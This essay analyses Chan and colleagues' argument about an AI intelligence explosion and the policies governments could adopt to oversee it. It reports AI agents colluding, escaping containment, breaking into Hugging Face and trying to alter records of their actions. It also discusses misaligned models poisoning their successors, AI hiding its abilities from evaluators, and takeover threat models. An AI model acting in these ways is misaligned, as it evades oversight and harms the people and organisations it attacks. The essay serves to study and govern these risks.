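Chan and colleagues write that if a software-driven intelligence explosion happens, "it could be the most consequential technological development in history". They repeat the claim in their conclusion and cite Good, who called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make. A machine that took over the work of inventing would influence every later technology, which is a reason to rank it above any single past invention.

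The claim is about the size of the effects, whether good or bad. The word "could" makes it fairly easy to defend, since a reader can accept it while thinking an explosion unlikely and doubting that its most extreme effects would follow. To refute it, a critic would have to show that the effects would almost certainly be modest.

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the rise of human life on Earth. He thought Good had described the runaway process correctly but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that the machine Good imagined would not be a tool for people, any more than people are tools for rabbits or chimpanzees.

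### The steps after the explosion

An intelligence explosion is, by definition, only a rapid improvement in AI. Chan and colleagues' claim that it could be the most consequential development in history depends on three further steps. AI systems would have to become better than human experts in most fields, and they would have to speed up technology in general. Control over the outcome might then pass to AI systems or to a small group of people.

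Nobody knows how much progress it would take to surpass human experts. Suppose superhuman systems are 15 years away at today's pace. Three years of progress in three months would count as an intelligence explosion, but if progress then returned to today's pace, superhuman systems would still be 12 years away.

AI systems must also be able to improve well beyond human level. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, an introduction to AI risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that they can, since once people have automated a task, computers have generally gone on to do it far better than people. In the board game Go, AI systems went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. But Go has a clear winner, so a system can practise by playing itself any number of times, and it cannot practise running a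 hospital that way. Go is therefore better evidence about mathematics and programming than about "most domains", the phrase Chan and colleagues use.

Superhuman systems would speed up technology in general only if a shortage of good ideas and skilled thinking is a large part of what holds it back. Chan's co-author Jack Clark thinks a general speed-up has already begun. In a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's October meeting, published in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he told economists and policymakers to expect all of science to move faster in the coming years. In mathematics, AI systems have supplied core insights for solving long-standing problems. Biologists have used AI to design viruses from scratch and to find new drug candidates, and AI systems can increasingly operate laboratory equipment remotely.

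Clark's examples are strongest in mathematics, where a proof is the finished product. A drug candidate still has to go through trials, so finding candidates faster is not yet evidence that treatments reach patients faster.

People as a whole could lose control if AI systems stopped doing what anyone wanted, or a few people could gain too much control if the systems obeyed only them. Making AI systems reliably obedient would help with the first problem but could make the second worse.

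### Benefits that would arrive early

Chan and colleagues expect an explosion to bring forward, by years or decades, benefits that AI would eventually help deliver anyway, such as medical cures and the large-scale manufacture of objects atom by atom. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI able to replace human researchers could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. They suggest that people might live much longer in good health, be richer than today's billionaires, and have better tools for cooperating and governing.

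Slow testing would limit these gains less than it might seem. Suppose a new drug takes four years to discover and eight to test. If AI systems made discovery instant, the whole process would take eight years instead of 12, which is only 1.5 times as fast. But AI systems might also discover the drug long before anyone else would have. If people would have discovered a cure in 2050 and AI systems find it in 2030, patients get it in 2038 instead of 2058, which is still 20 years sooner. Testing limits the gains more when each discovery depends on the results of the previous trial, because researchers then have to wait in every round.

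For humanity as a whole, the main benefit of an intelligence explosion is getting good things sooner. A cure that comes 20 years earlier could save the life of someone with a fatal disease, but some of the possible harms of an explosion are permanent. Whether the benefits outweigh the harms depends on how much risk the speed adds and how dangerous it is to wait. I. J. Good originally thought waiting was more dangerous.

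### Loss of oversight and control

Chan and colleagues list three dangers. One is that AI would improve faster than society could adapt, and the other two concern control. The first control danger begins inside AI companies, as people do less of the research. Researchers who design experiments and read the results have many chances to notice that something is wrong with a model. When AI systems do this work instead, people lose those chances and, over time, the expertise to recognise a problem.

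The company then has to use AI systems to watch other AI systems. Chan and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, and that recent generations of systems have become harder to oversee. Jeong Seung-pil (2026) reported in Korean for the news site iNews24 that co-author Dawn Song told *The Wall Street Journal* that people can no longer monitor AI agents without using AI.

This matters most if a system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. A misaligned system that prepared training data for its successor, or graded the successor's answers, could pass its goals on, which Chan and colleagues call "poisoning" the successor. Even a small risk would add up over many generations. If each new model had a 5% chance of acquiring a serious flaw that nobody caught, the chance that at least one of ten successive models had such a flaw would be about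 40%. The risk would add up the same way at today's pace, but developers would have months between models to find the flaw.

A misaligned system could also break out of the environment its developers run it in. Chan and colleagues' main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI set about 1,200 agents to work separately on tests of their skill at cyber operations. The agents instead worked together, gained unauthorised access to the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also tried to alter the records of their actions. According to Stan, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models by late September.

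The incident is good evidence that agents can evade containment and cooperate in ways nobody intended. It is weaker evidence that people could lose control permanently, because people discovered it and the agents did not establish themselves permanently outside OpenAI. It also does not show one model corrupting the next. Olson reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were also investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had done things that outside evaluators would consider problematic, although most are not known to have caused harm.

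Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems might keep running outside their developers' computers and form networks that people could not easily shut down. At the extreme, they think humanity could lose its influence over the future or die out. Bensinger and colleagues go much further and expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI with methods like today's. Their argument requires that the systems escape and pursue goals persistently, that those goals be the wrong ones, and that people be unable to stop the systems.

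Nobody has a reliable way to estimate the chance of this. Bensinger and colleagues quote two figures from Hinton. In one statement, he said governments should be told there is a 10% chance of human extinction within 20 years. In April 2024, he put the existential threat at more than 50%. The statements may not describe the same risk, but the gap between them suggests that any such number is only loosely supported.

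Some sceptics of an intelligence explosion accept part of this argument. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects people to keep doing the essential but hard-to-specify work of connecting one task to the next. In a note on Anthropic's automation figures, he argued that this bottleneck is good because it gives people enough chances to check and correct AI systems. But he added that full recursive self-improvement, with no people in the loop, could leave people without enough of those chances. He therefore considers such self-improvement a better target for regulation than compute.

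### Erosion of checks on power

The remaining danger could arise even if AI systems did exactly what their owners told them. Chan and colleagues argue that the checks within and between states, companies and branches of government work only while no one can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre everyone else. A court can restrain a government partly because the government needs officials to carry out its orders, some of whom will obey the court. Rival states deter each other partly because neither can be sure of disabling the other.

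An explosion could upset this balance by turning a small lead into a very large one. Chan and colleagues cite a finding from May 2026 that openly available models were about four months behind the best closed ones. At today's pace, software quality rises about 1.9-fold in four months, but in the last four months of their 17-month calculation, it rises more than 20-fold. A rival that stayed four months behind throughout would therefore fall much further behind in ability.

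This example assumes that the rival follows the same path and cannot catch up by stealing or copying the leader's work. A 20-fold advantage in software efficiency does not mean a 20-fold advantage in military strength, which also depends on weapons, soldiers and geography. Software would matter most directly in cyber operations, the example Chan and colleagues give.

If a government believed that another state was about to gain a permanent advantage, it would have a reason to threaten or attack that state first. Chan and colleagues warn in GovAI's summary that even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke international conflict. This danger would exist even if an intelligence explosion were impossible, because a government would only have to fear one enough to act.

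Within a country, the threat could come from anyone with privileged or secret access to the most capable systems. They might use AI to work out how to persuade particular decision-makers. In the longer run, AI systems could replace many of the people who carry out a state's work. Anyone who tries to seize power today needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. AI systems that followed orders would remove much of that obstacle. MacAskill and Moorhouse list takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by AI itself.

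### Reasons the effects could be smaller

Chan and colleagues accept several limits, including that superhuman skill might remain confined to a few fields for a long time. There is already some evidence of this. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) suggests that this might be the most important advance in mathematics in a century. Yet in the same month, Epoch AI found that no model it tested met the standard it expects of its own employees.

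Slow experiments, supply chains and regulation could also hold technology back. Narayanan points to software engineering as a precedent. Many companies now use AI to write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. It is unclear whether users are better off. Narayanan thinks the default expectation for AI research should be similar.

*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a post on the AI Futures Project's blog, disputes the claims in an earlier essay by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that advanced AI would spread slowly through society and that there are strict speed limits on AI progress. According to the post, Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety concerns to delay the use of AI for a very long time, perhaps decades.

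Slow adoption would probably limit the benefits more than the dangers. A cure helps people only after doctors adopt it, but AI agents can escape from the company that built them before anyone else has used them. A state can also use AI for cyberattacks without transforming its economy. If experiments and regulation slow technology down, an intelligence explosion could bring much of its risk before many of its benefits.

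Chan and colleagues also mention developments that could reduce the danger. AI systems could speed up safety research and help people agree on what to do. The spread of AI could preserve the balance of power by preventing any one state or company from keeping its lead, and advances that favour defenders could make conflict less likely. But wider access would also let more people misuse the technology, and AI companies could slow its spread by keeping their best systems in-house, where Chan and colleagues expect them to appear first.

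### Whether speed is the right concern

Noah Smith questions whether debates about AI safety should centre on an intelligence explosion. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he complains that almost every discussion of the subject in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent it. If steady progress would eventually produce the same systems, their dangers would remain even without an explosion.

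Chan and colleagues' own calculation gives this objection some support. In that calculation, an improvement that takes 17 months would take 40 months at today's pace, so steady progress would reach the same level less than two years later.

The bigger change is in how much time people have near the end, when the last five doublings take less than five months instead of almost two years. Over two years, developers could release several generations of models and learn from how each one behaved. In five months, a single three-month training run would take up more than half the time. Chan and colleagues would reply to Smith that speed is itself a danger, because it removes the time to adapt or to agree to slow down.

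That reply is stronger for some effects than for others:

| Effect | Would steady progress also lead to it? | What an explosion would add |
|---|---|---|
| Cures and new technologies | Probably, but later | Up to decades of earlier use |
| Loss of oversight and control | It could, once AI systems do most of the research | Less time to find flaws between one model and the next |
| One state or company far ahead of all others | Less likely, because a lead of a few months stays fairly small | A much larger gap in ability for the same lead in months |

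Smith's objection is therefore most persuasive about oversight, because a company that automated its research slowly could still end up with nobody who understood its models. It is less persuasive about the balance of power, because the value of a short lead depends largely on how fast progress is.

People who expect superintelligence soon usually believe that AI systems will automate AI research, that this will produce systems far more capable than people, and that those systems will transform the world. Williams notes that each belief combines a claim about the direction of AI development with a claim about its speed and scale. The best sceptical arguments count only against the speed and scale. They are reasons to think that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and the transformation more gradual than enthusiasts expect.

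Williams is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, partly because predictions of sudden, enormous change have usually been wrong. But Williams finds none of their arguments decisive, and the sceptics' forecasts of AI capabilities have often been too cautious. In 2022, a group of superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025. Forecasts of test scores are weak evidence of how quickly society will change. Still, Williams writes that if the enthusiasts are right, their view is "perhaps the most important truth in the history of humanity". Williams concludes that sceptics have to allow for the possibility that they are wrong, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

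## Why governments would have little time to act

A law takes about as long to pass whether AI is improving quickly or slowly, so the faster AI improves, the further it gets before the law takes effect. In their sixth premise, Chan and colleagues argue that progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments would have to prepare before it began.

### How far AI would get during a review or a debate

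If AI progress were ten times as fast as it is today, a year's worth of progress at the current pace would take about five weeks. AI would advance as much during a 30-day government review as it now does in 300 days, and as much during a one-year legislative process as it now does in ten years.

| Delay | Progress at today's pace | At twice today's pace | At ten times today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
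| A 30-day review of a new model | 30 days | 60 days | 300 days |
| Eleven weeks of debate | 11 weeks | 22 weeks | About 2 years |
| A one-year legislative process | 1 year | 2 years | 10 years |
| A defence that takes three years to build | 3 years | 6 years | 30 years |

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, publicly called for slower AI development. VandeHei and Allen (2026) noted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that eleven weeks later there were still no new laws.

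AI can change a great deal in ten years. In December 2016 researchers had not yet invented the transformer, so a legislator who began drafting a bill then would have had little reason to mention language models. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree.

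The figures in the table assume that the pace stays the same throughout the delay. In Chan and colleagues' calculation the pace keeps rising, so it matters when a government starts. A one-year legislative process that starts on the day AI systems take over all the research ends when progress is about 2.7 times as fast as today. One that starts five months later ends when progress is about ten times as fast, and AI has meanwhile advanced as much as it would in nearly three years at today's pace.

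### The first signs would appear inside companies

Governments might also learn of an intelligence explosion late. Companies use new models in their own research before they release them, so AI systems could take over much of that research without outsiders noticing. If a company keeps each new model to itself for three months, it is three months ahead of what the public can see. If progress were ten times faster, the same three-month delay would put the company ahead by as much progress as now takes two and a half years.

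CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, held an expert workshop in July 2025 and concluded that automated AI research could cause "major strategic surprise". It also found that better data might not settle whether AI progress will accelerate or level off, because experts on each side make different assumptions about how AI research works and could interpret the same figures differently. CSET still recommended collecting more data, since most of what outsiders know comes from information that companies choose to release.

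Caution about releasing models can make this problem worse. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful models can no longer be released safely. Amodei has confirmed that Anthropic recently pushed back its release schedule. Holding back a model stops the public from misusing it, but governments then know less about what AI can do unless the company tells them.

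### Defences that AI can and cannot speed up

Some threats would speed up more than the defences against them. AI could help people design both viruses and vaccines faster, but a virus copies itself and spreads without help. People have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient.

For example, suppose AI cuts the time needed to design a pathogen or a vaccine to a single day, but making and giving the vaccine still takes 20 weeks. If infections double every week, they multiply about a millionfold in that time. A better AI system could save at most one more day. To shorten the 20 weeks, a government would need to have paid for factories, stockpiles and staff beforehand.

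Chan and colleagues think attack and defence could keep pace with each other in cybersecurity because both are mostly digital. An AI system that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for a defender and write the fix. But they add that slow human organisations could hold defenders back. If a hospital needs two weeks to test a fix and restart its systems, it remains exposed during that time, however quickly the AI system wrote the fix.

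AI systems might become able to help with biological weapons before developers have adequate safeguards against misuse. Legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish, and by then the abilities they are meant to control might already exist.

### Preparing in advance and acting on evidence

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence about the benefits and risks emerges, rather than impose every restriction now. Writing a law, training inspectors and developing monitoring tools is slow but delays research little. Ordering a company to stop a project could delay research a great deal, but might take only a week if the legal power already existed. If research moved at ten times today's pace, that week would span ten weeks of present-day progress, while a new law that took a year to pass would span ten years of it.

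The US government has already shown that it can act quickly with existing powers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026). It used export controls, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), so it did not have to wait for Congress. But officials knew those models existed. They could not have done the same to a model that a company was using in secret.

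The hardest part of the plan is deciding what evidence should activate each measure. In *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), the Institute for Security and Technology found that an OpenAI proposal for regulating advanced AI relied on measurement methods, thresholds and assessors that mostly did not exist yet, and that policymakers would have to do much of the work of creating them. Chan and colleagues' plan has the same gap, which is a reason to start that work early. A government could require stronger evidence for more disruptive measures. For example, a suspicious rise in one indicator might justify sending in more auditors but not stopping a company's research.

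### Visibility

The first group of proposals would give governments data to test the premises about automation, the feedback loop and its bottlenecks. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report how much of their research AI systems do, how fast their software is improving, and how much compute, data and slow training runs limit that progress. Companies would also report how they divide their research spending, which economists need to know to better estimate r, the returns to research effort.

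California, New York and the European Union already have reporting frameworks for advanced AI. Chan and colleagues find that these frameworks either do not adequately cover AI research inside companies or do not specify which indicators to report.

Further reports would help governments judge whether people still control the research. In these reports, companies would explain how they decide to use an AI system more widely in-house, how they supervise it, whether it takes part in important research decisions, and what incidents it has caused.

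Because companies could choose metrics that make them look good, Chan and colleagues also suggest that independent evaluators test AI systems before companies use them internally, or that auditors work inside the companies. They cite as precedents the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at power plants, and the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises banks.

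Anthropic has voluntarily accepted a version of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he reported that the company had begun working with them. But access is of limited use to governments if the company decides what the evaluators may publish, and Anthropic withheld much of the evidence from METR's autumn assessment.

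### Steering and constraint

A second group of proposals would let governments slow the feedback loop. Governments could require companies to meet safety conditions, such as reliable monitoring of automated research, before they continue developing or using a system. They could also limit how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period, which Chan and colleagues call a "speed limit". In an emergency, they could arrange with data centre operators to pause particular research projects without shutting down everything else there.

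To reduce the risk of losing control, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies run some tests and research systems on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to outside networks. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July first had to reach the internet, which a properly isolated network would have made much harder.

Slowing down doesn't work well if only one company or country does it, because its competitors can overtake it. Chan and colleagues therefore want researchers to develop ways to verify compliance with domestic and international agreements before anyone needs them. One expert thinks slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties, according to CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Inspectors can count missiles, but a data centre may look the same from outside whether it is serving customers or running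 automated AI research.

Other measures would reduce the risk that a country attacks a rival for fear of falling behind. Governments could share reports of AI incidents, agree on early-warning signs, run war games, and make clear whether and how they would try to deter a rival from scaling up automated research. They could also use tax incentives, prizes or grants of compute to direct AI research towards safety or treatments for neglected diseases.

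### Adaptation

The third group of recommendations is for the case where an explosion happens anyway. Chan and colleagues recommend emergency plans for mass job losses, international crises and loss of control over AI systems. They also want governments to find safe ways to use AI in their own work, so that officials can respond faster. If an AI system could cut a month of analysis to a day, for instance, a government would have more time left to make decisions.

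But a government that replaced soldiers and civil servants with obedient AI systems would also remove a check on its own power. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* therefore suggests giving Congress a role in approving major government AI systems, like its role in approving senior officials. Chan's co-author Christoph Winter works at the institute.

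Chan and colleagues also propose requiring government AI systems to follow the law and publishing key information about them. They want citizens and civil society to have timely access to AI tools that can help them detect and challenge unlawful uses. For biological threats, they recommend funding better medical countermeasures, which could shorten the wait in the vaccine example.

### The cost of acting on weak evidence

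The evidence for an intelligence explosion is limited, and slowing AI down could delay cures and other benefits. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) reports that David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, thinks fears of AI are overblown and that the reaction "is becoming a panic". Amodei has a personal reason to worry about delay, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

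The harm from a slowdown would depend on what it prevents. A rule that held progress to today's pace for the 17 months in Chan and colleagues' calculation would delay the resulting systems by about 23 months. That would be a serious loss for anyone who would die in the meantime, and the harm would grow if the rule stayed in force for longer. But society would gain almost two years to find flaws in AI systems and prepare defences. Amodei argues that even one or two extra years spent making AI systems safer could greatly reduce the risk.

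This objection is weak against reporting requirements, because filing a report does not noticeably delay a cure. It is much stronger against a pause, so a pause should require better evidence.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers product liability to government approval. Under liability rules, companies pay for the harm their products cause, so they have a reason to be careful without waiting for a regulator. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's reply that AI needs regulation as well as liability. Mowshowitz agrees, because companies' incentives do not fully match the public's. Liability is also least useful for the worst outcomes, because courts award damages after the harm and no company could pay for a global catastrophe.

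### Who would benefit from the rules

Chan and colleagues concede that a badly designed system for slowing AI research might let a government hold back every company except a favoured one. They ask policymakers to weigh this danger against that of an unchecked intelligence explosion, but they do not propose a specific protection. Clear criteria that apply to every company would help, and they are easier to agree on before anyone knows which company will be ahead. Improvised emergency powers carry more risk of favouritism, because officials already know who would gain when they decide whom to restrict.

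In November Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside AI companies, and would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Sacks accused him of "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself. VandeHei and Allen report that Sacks argued large companies could absorb the fixed costs of the rules, but that such costs would be unworkable for the many small, customised models that businesses use.

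Supporters of regulation have similar worries. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The think tank Chatham House, in *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026), wants people to take Anthropic's warning seriously, but not to use it as cover for entrenching American AI companies or escalating the rivalry with China.

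These critics were responding to Amodei and Anthropic, not to Chan and colleagues, but several of Chan's co-authors also work for leading AI companies. Chan and colleagues partly answer the point about fixed costs by suggesting that the strictest reporting and auditing rules apply mainly to companies with the most capable AI research systems. Most small, customised models would be exempt. The researchers admit that choosing the threshold involves difficult trade-offs, and safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones anyone can download and modify.

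A harder problem is that slowing every company equally could preserve the leaders' advantage. Amodei says one merit of coordinated pacing is that leading companies would not have to sacrifice commercial advantage. They would probably not agree to slow down without that assurance, but it also gives them a reason to support the rules even if the danger is small. Their motives don't show whether the danger is real, but they are a good reason for governments to have independent people set the thresholds and check the companies' figures.

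### Whether any rule could keep up

If an intelligence explosion were fast enough, rules meant to slow it might come too late. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* predicts that AI development will speed up from months to "literally seconds". No regulator could respond that quickly, but the prediction is hard to reconcile with training runs that take weeks or months.

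At more plausible speeds, a rule requiring a wait between models could slow the loop. With a 90-day wait, a company could complete at most four rounds of improvement a year. To progress at ten times today's pace, it would need each round to deliver what now takes about two and a half years. With a 60-day wait, it could complete six rounds, each of which would need to deliver about 20 months' worth. Because the wait is automatic, officials would not have to react faster as AI improved.

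A company could get around such a rule by making many small updates, none of which counted as a new model, or it could break the rule secretly. Enforcing the wait would therefore require a good definition of a new model and inspectors with access to the company's research.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have proposed limits based on ability instead of time. As VandeHei and Allen describe the plan, companies would have to prove that their safeguards work before AI crossed the next ability threshold. Faster research would not help a company get past such a limit, but evaluators would have to measure an AI system's abilities correctly, even if it tried to hide them.

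### What governments had done by December 2026

The US government has set up a voluntary framework that can give it access to new AI models up to 30 days before release. Early access could help officials prepare for a model's effects, but it comes late for detecting an intelligence explosion, because the company may already have used the model in its own research for months. If the company kept working at ten times today's pace during the review, its software would become more than four times as efficient in those 30 days.

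In June, Amodei urged the government to make testing mandatory and have it cover the risks of automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that in mid-September neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to regulate.

On 29 September, the day after Chan and colleagues published their paper, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of several AI companies, including Amodei, Brockman, Elon Musk and the chief executives of Google, Meta and Nvidia. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies agreed to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and create board committees to review the results. These steps resemble some of the visibility proposals,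 but the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", carries no legal penalty for companies that break it. Its text leaves open the possibility of making these steps law later.

After a summit in September, the United States and China also announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei welcomed the reporting channel, which is similar to the incident-sharing that Chan and colleagues recommend. In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham has called for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

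When Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). A reporting channel could help either country explain an accident before the other mistook it for an attack. But it would not let either country check how fast the other's AI research was moving, and they would need to check this to enforce an agreement to slow down.
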